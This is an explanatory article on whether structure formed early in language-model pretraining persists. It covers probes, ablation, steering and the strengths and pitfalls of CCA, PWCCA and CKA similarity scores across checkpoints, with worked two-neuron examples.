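# Persistence of Features and Circuits Formed Early in Language-Model Pretraining

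## What can persist inside a model during pretraining

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its output depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which developers start from random weights and run billions or trillions of tokens through the network. At each step, the training program measures how badly the model predicted one batch of text, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This measure, called the loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A *p* of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a *p* of 0.9 gives 0.11 nats. A much shorter phase, post-training, then turns the text predictor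 into an assistant.

Some structure appears inside the network very quickly. *Basic facts about language models during training*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, tracked the table of vectors that represent individual tokens in Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. Letters and digits soon formed clear groups, which stayed broadly the same for the rest of the run. It is harder to say whether this is typical. Structure from the first percent of training could survive to the end, be rebuilt in another form, or vanish. Researchers can find out because a few developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intermediate points of a run.

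The loss curve alone can't show whether structure formed early in training persists. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many dimensions a model's internal vectors effectively occupy. In both Pythia and OLMo-2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, that number collapsed, expanded, then shrank again while the loss fell almost steadily.

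Persistence matters in practice because post-training uses little data compared with pretraining. For Olmo 3 7B, the successor to OLMo-2, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining and 45 billion of post-training, which is under 1% as many. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found internal directions for traits such as sycophancy very early in a run, and they argue that pretraining is the natural place to intervene on a model's character. Such proposals assume that something formed early lasts, but late training can also change a model. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) retrained the last 7% or 21% of a run on text in which they had made most pronouns feminine, and the model's score on a targeted measure of gender bias improved.

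### What the network is made of

The models discussed here are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. According to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), OLMo-2 7B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The width is the number of values in the vector that the network holds for each token position in the text. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. Later layers receive information from earlier ones only through this running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. The numbers that a particular text produces are called activations, and a layer's representation of a set of texts is the pattern of its activations across them.

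A layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions, so the vector at one word can include information from an earlier word. The MLP processes each position separately, using a large set of hidden units called neurons. Apertus 8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, for a total of 1,024. OpenCoder-1.5B, a small model for program code, has 6,144 neurons in each of its 24 layers, for a total of 147,456.

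A feature is a direction in activation space that corresponds to one recognisable property of the input, such as the sentence having a plural subject. The network represents the property by how far the activation vector extends along that direction, which usually involves many coordinates. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one task, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

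### Three tests

A linear probe tests whether a layer contains a piece of information. The researcher records activation vectors *h* for many labelled sentences and fits a weight vector *w* so that the sign of *w·h* matches the label. If the probe is accurate on new sentences, a weighted sum of the layer's activations is enough to extract the information. The probe does not show whether the model uses that information.

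Ablation tests whether a model uses a component. The researcher removes the component, typically by setting its output to zero or to its average, and measures how much worse the model performs. Removing a large enough part of a network may hurt performance whatever that part does, so the result needs a baseline. For example, Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, compared the rise in loss from removing the 7,373 OpenCoder neurons that respond most strongly to a piece of Python grammar with the rise from removing random sets of the same size.

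Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model writes, and checks whether the text changes accordingly. Moskvoretskii and colleagues build the direction *v* as a difference of averages: the mean activation over text that shows a trait, minus the mean over text that shows its opposite. They then replace the residual stream *h* at one layer with

*h* + *c* · *μ* · *v* / ‖*v*‖

where ‖*v*‖ is the length of *v*, *μ* is the typical length of *h* in the model under test, and *c* sets the strength. With *c* = 0.5 the push is half as long as a typical activation. The scaling by *μ* matters for comparisons across training, because activation lengths vary a great deal between checkpoints, above all the early ones. They also steered with random directions and with directions built from the same data under shuffled labels. Both did next to nothing to the trait scores, while the real directions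 had effects three to ten times as large. What steering establishes is that pushing along a direction moves behaviour. The model may or may not rely on that direction when nobody is pushing.

### Four ways to last

A claim that something "persists" from one checkpoint to another can mean any of the following, and people do not always specify which.

- *Function*: the model still does the task equally well. Its loss or accuracy on the relevant text is the measure, with no need to look inside.
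- *Readout*: the information is still there for a probe, provided that the researcher fits a new probe at each checkpoint.
- *Direction*: the information still lies along the same line. The usual measure is the cosine between the old and new directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Using an old probe or an old steering vector on a newer checkpoint, without refitting, is a related test.
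- *Parts*: the same heads or neurons still do the work, as shown by ablation or by comparing lists of the most responsive units.

One of these can easily persist without another. A model can keep information that its later layers have stopped using, in which case readout persists without function. A direction can stay the same while a different head takes over writing to it. A neuron can also persist while its output weights shift, so that it writes along a new direction.

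In real models, some properties of a feature can persist while others change. In Wilam's study, OpenCoder's loss at positions where Python's grammar dictates the next token stopped falling within the first 4% of training, and probes stayed about 99.8% accurate at each of the three checkpoints where Wilam ran them, yet the set of most responsive neurons was still changing at the last checkpoint. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that their earliest usable trait directions could still steer the finished model, although they had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones. That is low but well above chance, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. The practical baseline is likely to be higher because real activations do not fill their space evenly.

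### A direction that turns by 90 degrees

A layer with just two neurons can show how function and readout can survive while direction and parts do not. Suppose the layer represents whether a sentence's subject is plural (*s* = +1) or singular (*s* = −1) and whether its tense is past (*t* = +1) or present (*t* = −1). At an early checkpoint, the activation is (*s*, *t*), so a probe for plurality with weights (1, 0) returns *s* and is always right.

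By a later checkpoint the whole arrangement has turned a quarter-circle anticlockwise, which sends (*s*, *t*) to (−*t*, *s*).

| Sentence | Early activation | Late activation | Old probe (1, 0) on late activation | Refitted probe (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plural, past | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1, wrong | +1, right |
| plural, present | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | +1, right | +1, right |
| singular, past | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | −1, right | −1, right |
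| singular, present | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | +1, wrong | −1, right |

The old probe classifies two of the four sentences correctly, which is chance level. Its output now tracks tense, with the sign reversed. The refitted probe classifies all four correctly. The cosine between the two probe directions is 0.

The other tests change in the same way. Ablating the first neuron removes plurality at the early checkpoint, but at the late one it removes tense instead. Adding (2, 0) to the activation makes a singular sentence plural at the early checkpoint but affects only tense at the late one. If the next layer's weights have rotated by the same 90 degrees, the model's output for every sentence is the same at both checkpoints, so the loss is unchanged and does nothing to prevent the rotation. Anyone relying on the old probe would wrongly conclude that the model no longer represents plurality.

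After a smaller turn, by an angle *θ*, the old probe returns *s* cos *θ* − *t* sin *θ*. This has the correct sign as long as *θ* is below 45 degrees, and beyond that the probe's accuracy drops abruptly to chance. The threshold depends on how far tense moves the activation relative to plurality. If tense moved it only a third as far, the old probe would stay accurate up to about 72 degrees. An old probe can therefore classify perfectly after a substantial turn, and its failure does not show how far the direction has turned.

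Similarity scores such as CCA and CKA avoid part of this problem by comparing whole representations. Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders also avoid part of it, by learning a dictionary of features to follow across checkpoints.

### The models with published checkpoints

Developers of the most capable commercial models do not publish their checkpoints, so nearly all the evidence comes from a handful of much smaller open models.

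Pythia is the oldest of these and probably the most convenient. Biderman and colleagues trained eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order, so a difference between a small and a large model cannot come from the data. They trained the full set twice, once with near-duplicate documents removed. Each model has 154 checkpoints, including ten within the first 512 steps. Older write-ups use different names for the sizes. For example, Conjecture's "125M" is now called Pythia 160M.

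The OLMo family is larger and closer to current practice. The published checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B start 1 billion tokens into a run of about 4 trillion. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released every intermediate checkpoint of the newer 7B and 32B models, including those from two short stages after the main run: "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and instructions, and an extension to longer documents. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, trained an 8B and a 70B model, each on 15 trillion tokens from more than 1,800 languages. OpenCoder-1.5B is useful because Wilam could examine it at 35 closely spaced points in training.

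| Model | Tokens in the main run | Earliest checkpoint after training starts | Spacing after that | 1% of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all sizes | 300 billion | 2.1 million tokens | doubling up to step 512, then every 2.1 billion | 3 billion |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion | 4.2 billion | about every 4 billion | 59 billion |
| Apertus 8B | 15 trillion | 210 billion | about every 210 billion | 150 billion |
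| OpenCoder-1.5B | 2.03 trillion | 4.2 billion | every 4.2 billion up to 84 billion, then each 1.25 times the last | 20 billion |

### How early is "early"?

Some papers date events by training step, others by tokens or by percentage of the run. Multiplying the step number by the number of tokens in a batch converts steps to tokens. A Pythia batch is 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, and the run lasts 143,000 steps. Step 1,000 comes after about 2.1 billion tokens, or 0.7% of the run, and step 20,000 comes after about 42 billion, or 14%. Olmo 3 7B and OpenCoder batches hold about twice as many tokens, so step 1,000 comes after about 4.2 billion tokens in both, which is 0.07% of Olmo 3 7B's run and 0.2% of OpenCoder's.

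"Early" can refer to very different amounts of training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues date the first trait directions in Olmo 3 to 0.22% of pretraining, roughly 13 billion tokens. Pythia reaches that many tokens at about step 6,000, 4% of its run. Wilam's "first 4%" is 84 billion tokens, more than a quarter of a full Pythia run. The first Apertus 8B checkpoint, at 1.4% of the run, comes after 70% as many tokens as a full Pythia run. Biderman and colleagues found that in the larger Pythia models, the frequency of a term in the training text began to predict accuracy on tasks involving that term after step 65,000, or 136 billion tokens. If the same change happened at the same token count in Apertus, every published checkpoint would come after it.

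Training progress can be measured in tokens or as a percentage of the run, and the better unit depends on the purpose. Tokens measure how much data the model has trained on. Percentages track the learning-rate schedule more closely. The schedule sets the size of each weight update, and large updates can keep internal structure changing. But schedules also differ between models. Olmo 3 7B raises its learning rate from a low start over its first 2,000 steps (about 8 billion tokens), and its earliest checkpoint comes from the middle of this warm-up, whereas OpenCoder's learning rate stays constant for almost the whole run. To put several suites on a common footing, *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares models over at most their first trillion tokens, which covers all of Pythia and about 17% of Olmo 3 7B.

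Pretraining can resume after a run ends. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) continues pretraining the 8B model for roughly 4 trillion more tokens of text, images and audio, again with published checkpoints. This extends the original run by about a quarter, so a feature that lasted to the end of Apertus 1.0 could still be lost.

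## How CCA and CKA compare two checkpoints

As in the rotation example, a network can rearrange its neurons without changing its output. The simplest way to check whether a layer has changed therefore fails, because it compares each neuron's activations at an early checkpoint with the same neuron's activations at the final one. If two neurons trade places between the checkpoints, this comparison shows both as completely changed.

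There is no reason to expect neuron 17 in one network to correspond to neuron 17 in another trained from a different seed. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) trained two small networks on the same toy task and plotted the most active neurons of each. The plots looked unrelated, but when they compared weighted sums of neurons, they found directions in the two networks whose activations were almost identical.

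Comparing weights does not solve the problem either. *When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?* (2026) compares several pretrained checkpoints of models for relational databases. Two had fairly similar weights, but one of them was the outlier of the group in its late-layer activations.

### Two matrices from the same inputs

CCA and CKA compare two checkpoints' activations on a fixed set of *n* inputs. For a language model, an input is usually one token position in a fixed text. The researcher runs the early checkpoint on all the inputs and records the *p* activation values of one layer for each, which gives a matrix *X* with *n* rows and *p* columns. The later checkpoint gives a matrix *Y* in the same way. Row 5 of both matrices belongs to the same token, but column 5 of *X* need not correspond to column 5 of *Y*.

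Each column holds one neuron's responses to all the inputs. Raghu and colleagues treat the layer as the space its columns span, which is the set of all weighted sums of its neurons' responses. A linear probe also computes a weighted sum, so this space contains everything a linear probe could read from the layer.

Before scoring, the researcher subtracts each column's mean, so none of the scores below change if training adds the same constant vector to every activation.

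### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for weighted sums of neurons that agree across the two checkpoints. It picks a weight vector *w*₁ for *X* and *v*₁ for *Y* so that the signals *Xw*₁ and *Yv*₁ have the highest possible correlation, *ρ*₁. Then it picks a second pair with the highest correlation *ρ*₂, under the condition that the new signals are perpendicular to the old ones. It continues until it has *p* correlations, each between 0 and 1. The usual summary is their average:

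mean CCA = (*ρ*₁ + *ρ*₂ + … + *ρₚ*) / *p*

In practice, a singular value decomposition finds all the pairs at once. Let *Q_X* be a matrix whose columns have length 1, are perpendicular to one another and span the same space as the columns of *X*, and let *Q_Y* be the same for *Y*. The correlations are the singular values of *Q_X*ᵀ*Q_Y*, which are the factors by which that matrix scales vectors along its main directions.

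Mean CCA depends only on the spaces spanned by the columns of *X* and *Y*, so it stays the same under any invertible linear change. If *Y* = *XA* for an invertible matrix *A*, the two spaces are identical and the score is 1, whether *A* rotates the activations, stretches some directions or shears them. Raghu and colleagues wanted this property because the next layer begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix, which could include *A*⁻¹ and cancel the change.

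Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, object that training does not treat layers as equivalent just because an invertible linear transformation maps one to the other. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which activations vary most, so rescaling a direction changes what the network learns next. They also prove that a score that ignores such transformations is useless when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, because any two such layers then typically score 1. Comparing checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, which has a width of 4,096, therefore requires many more than 4,096 token positions.

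### Giving less weight to noise

Mean CCA counts every direction equally, including hundreds along which the activations barely vary. SVCCA drops those before computing the correlations. It applies a singular value decomposition (SVD) to each matrix, which splits the activations into perpendicular directions ordered by how much they vary, and keeps the top ones until they explain 99% of the variance. CCA then runs on what remains:

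SVCCA = (*ρ*₁ + … + *ρₘ*) / *m*

where *m* is the smaller of the two numbers of directions kept. In an image classifier, Raghu and colleagues found that the top 25 directions from this procedure preserved nearly all the accuracy of a 512-neuron layer, so most of the layer's directions contributed little.

One version of the 99% rule sums the squared singular values, which are proportional to variance, while the version in the appendix of *SVCCA* sums the singular values themselves. For a layer with singular values 20 and 1, the squared version gives the top direction 400/401 of the total, or 99.8%, and keeps only that direction. The unsquared version gives it 20/21, or 95%, and keeps both. Two papers that both report SVCCA at 99% may therefore have compared different sets of directions.

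Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the directions but weights them. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, introduced it after noticing that many of a layer's correlations with its final state were still changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. They compared an early checkpoint with the midpoint of training, picked the 100 best-matched and the 100 worst-matched directions, and followed both sets. The well-matched directions stayed stable, while the others soon stopped correlating with the layer at all. Since they chose the sets by their match at the midpoint, only the second half of training is independent evidence of stability. The score is

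PWCCA = (*α*₁*ρ*₁ + … + *αₚρₚ*) / (*α*₁ + … + *αₚ*), with *αᵢ* = |*hᵢ* · *x*₁| + … + |*hᵢ* · *xₚ*|

Here *hᵢ* is the signal *Xwᵢ* rescaled to length 1, and *x*₁ to *xₚ* are the columns of *X*. A direction gets a large weight if many neurons' responses line up with it. Morcos and colleagues tested the score on artificial data with a known shared part and a growing proportion of noise. Mean CCA fell sharply, SVCCA fell less, and PWCCA stayed close to the true similarity.

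PWCCA computes its weights from *X* alone, so swapping the two checkpoints can change the score. Rotating *X* can change it too, because the sum of absolute values depends on which axes the neurons lie along. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such measures, lists PWCCA as sensitive even to reordering the neurons. That looks like an error, since the sum runs over all the neurons and so doesn't depend on their order. If the change from one checkpoint to the other is purely linear, so that *Y* = *XA*, the score is still 1, because every *ρᵢ* is 1 and so is any weighted average of them.

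### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith and colleagues took a different route with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares pairs of inputs instead of neurons. The matrix *XX*ᵀ has one row and one column per input, and each entry is the dot product of two inputs' activation vectors, a measure of how alike the early checkpoint represents them. *YY*ᵀ holds the same for the later checkpoint. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables, treating each as one long vector. For centred matrices it equals

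CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖*M*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *M*. The score runs from 0 to 1. The formula is also cheap: with 20,000 inputs, *XX*ᵀ would have 400 million entries, whereas *Y*ᵀ*X* at a width of 4,096 has about 17 million.

Rotating all the activations leaves their dot products unchanged, and multiplying them all by the same number scales CKA's numerator and denominator equally. CKA therefore stays the same under rotation (including reflection and reordering of neurons) and uniform scaling, but it generally changes if one direction is stretched more than another.

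The relation to CCA is easier to see with both scores in terms of variance. Let *u*₁, *u*₂, … be the perpendicular, unit-length signals along which *X* varies, with variances proportional to *λ*₁, *λ*₂, …, and let *v*₁, *v*₂, … and *μ*₁, *μ*₂, … be the same for *Y* (these *v*'s are not the CCA weights above). Then

CKA = Σ *λᵢμⱼ*(*uᵢ* · *vⱼ*)² / (√Σ*λᵢ*² · √Σ*μⱼ*²)

Dropping the *λ* and *μ* terms and dividing the remaining sum over (*uᵢ* · *vⱼ*)² by *p* gives the mean squared CCA correlation. CKA is in effect CCA with each pair of directions weighted by its variance in both checkpoints, so the few directions with the most variance dominate the result. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) uses the same decomposition to show that measuring only a sample of a layer's neurons lowers both scores. This is a problem for brain recordings,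 but a researcher with a checkpoint can avoid it by using the whole layer.

To compare the scores, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different seeds. For each layer, they checked whether the layer with the highest similarity score in another copy was the one at the same depth. This was true 99.3% of the time for linear CKA, 11.1% for PWCCA, 9.9% for SVCCA and 1.4% for mean CCA.

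This result did much to make CKA the default, and *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) calls it a standard tool for studying how training changes language models. But CKA's lead did not carry over to transformers. In the same test on ten small translation models, using activations taken after each sublayer's output is added to the residual stream, mean CCA found the right sublayer 90.9% of the time, PWCCA 87.0% and linear CKA 73.6%. Both tests compare different seeds, so neither shows which score best tracks change within a single run.

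### A two-neuron layer, scored by hand

The sentences from the earlier rotation example make a small enough matrix to work through. Let column *a* record whether each of the four sentences is plural and column *b* whether it is past tense, both scaled to length 1:

*a* = (½, ½, −½, −½) and *b* = (½, −½, ½, −½)

Each column sums to 0, and the two columns are perpendicular. With *X* = (*a*, *b*), *X*ᵀ*X* is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so ‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ = √2 ≈ 1.414.

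Suppose first that the later layer is a rotated copy, *Y* = *XU*, where *U* is a rotation matrix. Then *Y*ᵀ*X* is *U*ᵀ, whose squared entries sum to 2, and ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖ is again √2. CKA is therefore 2/(√2 · √2) = 1, its maximum. This includes the quarter turn in that example, even though the old probe for plurality performed no better than chance on the rotated layer.

Now suppose training multiplies the plurality column by 3 and leaves the tense column unchanged, so *Y* = (3*a*, *b*). *Y*ᵀ*X* has 3 and 1 on its diagonal, whose squares sum to 10. *Y*ᵀ*Y* has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, so ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖ = √82 ≈ 9.055. CKA is 10/(1.414 × 9.055), or about 0.78. Mean CCA is still 1, because 3*a* correlates perfectly with *a* and *b* with itself.

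The table also includes two harder cases. In the first, the plurality column is 20 times as long as the tense column at the early checkpoint, and the reverse is true at the later one. In the second, the plurality column stays three times as long as the other column, but the other column changes from encoding tense to encoding an unrelated property *c*, such as whether the sentence is a question.

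| Early layer | Later layer | Mean CCA | SVCCA | PWCCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (*a*, *b*) | rotated copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (*a*, *b*) | (3*a*, *b*) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| (20*a*, *b*) | (*a*, 20*b*) | 1 | 0 with squared rule, 1 with unsquared | 1 | 0.005 |
| (3*a*, *b*) | (3*a*, *c*) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

In the third row, CKA is almost 0 even though a refitted probe could still read both properties perfectly. In the last row, the layer no longer encodes tense at all, but CKA is almost 1 because tense accounted for very little of the variance.

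### What "the layer did not change" can mean

If the mean CCA between two checkpoints is 1, a refitted linear probe can extract from the later checkpoint every signal that a linear probe could extract from the early one. A signal may still have changed direction, come to depend on different parts of the model, or become very weak. A CKA of 1 is a stronger condition, because it means the distances between all the inputs are the same at both checkpoints up to one common factor. The layer may still have rotated, so an old probe or steering vector may fail on it.

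Neither CCA nor CKA measures whether two checkpoints produce similar outputs. Klabunde and colleagues point out that models can have similar representations but different outputs, or the reverse.

In practice, scores also fall below 1, and it is hard to tell from a value like 0.9 what persisted. According to *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026), two layers can have high CKA while encoding different features, or low CKA while still supporting related ones.

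The score also depends on the input text. *PRISM* (2026), a study of the mid-training stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, runs the same text through the checkpoints before and after that stage, averages each layer's activations over the text and computes linear CKA. At the last layer of one model, the score was about 0.63 on school mathematics problems and about 0.89 on Wikipedia and general web text. A careful claim about how much a layer changed therefore specifies the score, the inputs and the two checkpoints.

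### One curve per layer

To follow a whole run, researchers usually fix one set of inputs and run every checkpoint on it. They then score each layer against the same layer at the end of training:

*s*(*l*, *t*) = CKA(*X* at layer *l* and checkpoint *t*, *X* at layer *l* and the final checkpoint)

Plotting *s* against *t* gives one curve per layer. Every curve reaches 1 at the last checkpoint, where the score compares a layer with itself. If a layer's curve gets close to 1 early, that layer soon resembled its final state. Raghu and colleagues drew these curves with SVCCA for image classifiers, and Morcos and colleagues drew them with PWCCA for small recurrent language models. The order in which the curves rise is the main evidence on bottom-up convergence, the claim that layers near the input settle before layers near the output.

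The spacing of the checkpoints limits what a curve can show. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) plots curves for three small Pythia models, using a score based on learned dictionaries instead of CKA, with one point every 10,000 steps, or 7% of the run. The curves therefore miss anything that forms and fades within the first 7%.

Comparing each checkpoint with the next one measures the rate of change. Suppose the stretch by 3 in the example above happens gradually over twelve checkpoints, each multiplying plurality by about 1.1. Every neighbouring pair has a CKA above 0.995, which suggests that the layer is barely changing, yet the first and last checkpoints score 0.78. A layer may also hold one arrangement for most of the run and reorganise once near the end. CKA between neighbouring checkpoints would then stay near 1 except for a single dip, while CKA with the final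 checkpoint would stay low until the reorganisation. Those low scores alone can't distinguish this layer from one that changed throughout the run.

Scores between neighbouring checkpoints also depend on how far apart the checkpoints are. Where the gaps widen, as they do early in Pythia's run, a falling score could mean faster change or just a longer interval. Scores against the final checkpoint avoid this problem but depend on where the developers stopped training. If pretraining resumes, as it did for Apertus 8B, the final checkpoint changes, and so does every curve measured against it.

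Some studies use other reference points. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) compares an OLMo model's pretraining checkpoints with the untrained network to measure how far the model has moved from its random start. It compares later-stage checkpoints with the end of pretraining. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) correlates the middle-layer activations of every pair of checkpoints to find when the representation shifts. A table of all pairs includes the scores for neighbouring checkpoints next to its diagonal and the scores against the final checkpoint in its last column.

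To test whether early structure lasts, it is natural to compare an early checkpoint with every later one. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* does this for an image model, comparing layer 8 after the first of 120 passes through the data with all 12 layers after every pass. Including the other layers matters because a representation can move from the layer where it formed to another. With PWCCA, the early checkpoint should supply *X* so that the weighting reflects what was prominent then rather than later.

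## Where similarity scores mislead about change

A similarity curve can stay high while a layer loses information, and it can fall while the network still computes the same thing. Researchers have traced most of these errors to specific causes, and one can often predict their size with simple arithmetic.

### Too few inputs or too few neurons

Kornblith and colleagues proved that CCA is useless when a layer has as many neurons as there are inputs, but it becomes unreliable well before that point. After centring, the activations of a layer with *p* neurons on *n* inputs span up to *p* dimensions of an (*n* − 1)-dimensional space. Two *p*-dimensional subspaces of that space must share at least 2*p* − (*n* − 1) dimensions, and the CCA correlation along each shared dimension is exactly 1. On 5,000 token positions, two layers of width 4,096 share at least 3,193 dimensions, so their mean CCA is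 at least about 0.78 even if they come from unrelated models.

With 20,000 positions, two unrelated layers don't have to overlap, but they still do by chance. Their mean squared correlation is about *p*/(*n* − 1), or 0.2, where *p* is the number of dimensions in each layer and *n* is the number of positions. Reducing it to 0.01 takes around 410,000 positions.

CKA has a milder form of the same bias. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) considers two independent sets of activations that vary equally in all directions. The squared entries of the covariance matrix between them add up on average to *d*ₓ*d*ᵧ/(*n* − 1) rather than 0, where *d*ₓ and *d*ᵧ are the widths and *n* is the number of inputs. The CKA expected by chance therefore grows roughly as width divided by the number of inputs. For two layers of width 4,096 and 20,000 inputs, it is about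 0.17.

CKA compares tables of dot products between activation vectors, and it can give unrelated representations a high similarity score when there are many dimensions and few inputs. In that case, random activation vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so each table has large numbers on its diagonal and small ones elsewhere, and any two such tables look alike. An estimator described in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) sets the diagonals to zero, which removes most of this false agreement.

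Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, which lowers the chance level. The chance level depends on the effective number of dimensions, (Σ*λᵢ*)²/Σ*λᵢ*², where the *λᵢ* are the variances along the layer's main directions. If that number is 50, chance CKA on 20,000 inputs is about 0.0025. Li and colleagues found that the effective number of dimensions changes during pretraining, so the chance level can shift between checkpoints even though the width stays the same.

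Measuring only a sample of the neurons lowers both scores instead. Kang and colleagues attribute this to errors in estimating the layer's main directions. As the sample shrinks, the estimated directions mix with one another and diverge from the true ones, starting with the weakest. Their theory treats sampling as a random projection of the full layer onto fewer dimensions, so researchers who compress activations this way to save memory would reintroduce the bias even with access to every neuron.

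### A concept can vanish while CKA stays at 0.99

Take the two-neuron layer from the earlier examples, with the plurality column three times as long as the tense column, so *X* = (3*a*, *b*). The layer's singular values are 3 and 1. Suppose that training then wipes out tense and leaves *Y* = (3*a*, 0). *Y*ᵀ*X* has a single non-zero entry, 9, whose square is 81. ‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ is √(81 + 1) ≈ 9.055 and ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖ is 9, so

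CKA = 81 / (9.055 × 9) = 81 / 81.5 ≈ 0.994

If a layer encodes two features in separate directions, one with 90% of the variance and the other with 10%, losing the smaller one lowers the CKA score by only 0.006. CKA works with squared variances, so the smaller direction gets 1/81 of the larger one's weight.

CKA can understate change even more in a larger layer. Suppose one direction has a singular value of 20, a hundred others have a singular value of 1 each, and training deletes those hundred. The deleted directions held 20% of the variance, yet the CKA between the layer before and after is 400/√160,100, or about 0.9997.

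| Score | 3 and 1, weaker direction lost | 20 and a hundred 1s, all hundred lost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.994 | 0.9997 |
| SVCCA | 1 | 1 |
| PWCCA, weights from the early layer | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Mean CCA, lost directions counted as 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Procrustes distance (0 = identical, 2 = maximum) | 0.10 | 0.21 |

SVCCA does worst here. It returns 1 because the later layer has only one direction left, and that direction matches perfectly. PWCCA also returns 1 if the two checkpoints are swapped.

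The last row shows the orthogonal Procrustes distance, a classical measure. It is the squared distance that remains after scaling both sets of activations to the same total size and rotating one to fit the other as closely as possible. When two layers share the same main directions, this is the sum of squared differences between their singular values, so a weak direction still contributes to the distance.

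Whether this matters depends on what real models store in their weak directions. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, 2021) examined this question in BERT base, a text model with 768 neurons per layer. They deleted the last layer's principal components (perpendicular directions of variation) one after another, starting with the lowest-variance one, and measured how well a linear probe could still predict a sentence's sentiment. They counted a change as detectable once the similarity score between the original and reduced layers was worse than that between two models trained from different seeds.

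CKA crossed that threshold only after 97% of the components had been deleted, leaving about 23. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. The Procrustes distance crossed the threshold with about 85% of components deleted and accuracy at 70%, and PWCCA with about 55% deleted and accuracy at 75%. PWCCA crossed with the least damage to the probe, but that doesn't make it the better score. In the same models, it rated layer 7 of one network as further from layer 7 of a network trained with a different seed than from any other layer of its own network. Seed noise that large can make two equally good runs look like different kinds of model.

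### Low CKA without any change in the computation

CKA can also drop for no functional reason. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove what happens when someone copies a set of activations and shifts part of the copy by a distance *c* in some direction. As *c* grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy tends to

*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) · ‖mean of the unshifted points‖² / (mean of ‖*x*‖²) · √*D*

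where *ρ* is the fraction of points that stayed put and *D* is the effective number of dimensions defined above. The same limit covers one outlier, because moving one point away from the rest is the same, after centring, as moving the rest away from it. Then *ρ* is 1/*n*. With 10,000 inputs, a *D* of 50 and an outlier that started at typical length, CKA tends to about 0.0007, although 9,999 activation vectors have not moved relative to one another. And if the next layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of the shift, the shift has no effect on anything downstream.

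In one experiment, researchers took the last hidden layer's representations of 10,000 training images from a small image classifier and fitted linear boundaries that separated the classes with about 91% accuracy. They then moved the representations of one class further away without crossing a boundary. The similarity score CKA fell quickly towards 0, while the same boundaries still classified over 90% of the images correctly. Moving the representation of a single image also lowered the score, but only at much larger distances.

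A second experiment retrained the network to keep its original outputs while making its CKA map (the table of scores between every pair of its layers) match a chosen target. Pushing all layers towards similarity, or all towards dissimilarity, lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point from the original 85.9%. Targets shaped like a Christmas tree and a goblin led to similar losses in accuracy. In the network whose layers were pushed towards similarity, a group of images from one class had moved away from the rest, although the training objective did not require this.

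Outliers also arise in ordinary training runs, without any deliberate manipulation. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a few dominant inputs with shared characteristics produced the large blocks of high similarity in the CKA maps of big image networks. In a language model, if some token positions have far longer activation vectors than the others at one checkpoint but not at the next, CKA between the two checkpoints will fall for reasons that have little to do with the other positions. Recomputing the score without the longest 1% of vectors is an easy way to check for this.

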